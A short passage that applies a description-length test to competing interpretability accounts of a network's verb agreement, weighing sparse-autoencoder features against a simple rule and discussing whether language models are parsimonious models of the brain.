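Dennett's test also counts the length of the description. Suppose a simple account of a network's verbs, "it copies the number of the first noun", is wrong for 4.2% of sentences. Correcting its errors takes 251 bits per 1,000 sentences. A second account adds ten autoencoder entries and cuts the error rate to 2%, which takes 141 bits to correct, a saving of 110. But specifying each entry from a list of a million takes about 20 bits, or 200 bits for all ten, so the simple account is better for 1,000 sentences. If the second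 account keeps its advantage over 10,000 sentences, it saves about 1,100 bits for the same 200 and is much better than the simple one.

This favours the autoencoder because it leaves out the directions, each of which is a list of thousands of numbers. Leaving them out is fair only if the same directions also help with other tasks, such as handling pronouns or translation, so that the added complexity is spread across them. A direction that works for only one task has to improve the account of that task enough to justify all of its numbers.

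The simplicity of a description is harder to judge for the brain. Nastase and colleagues call language models more parsimonious than the alternatives because one way of learning covers sounds, grammar and meaning, which linguists usually treat with separate theories. The description is fairly short if we count the learning procedure and treat the training text as given, but much longer than a grammar book if we count the trained weights, of which GPT-2 XL alone has about 1.5 billion. Compared with those weights, "the verb agrees with its subject" is a far simpler description, and a useful one as long as it keeps predicting what people say.
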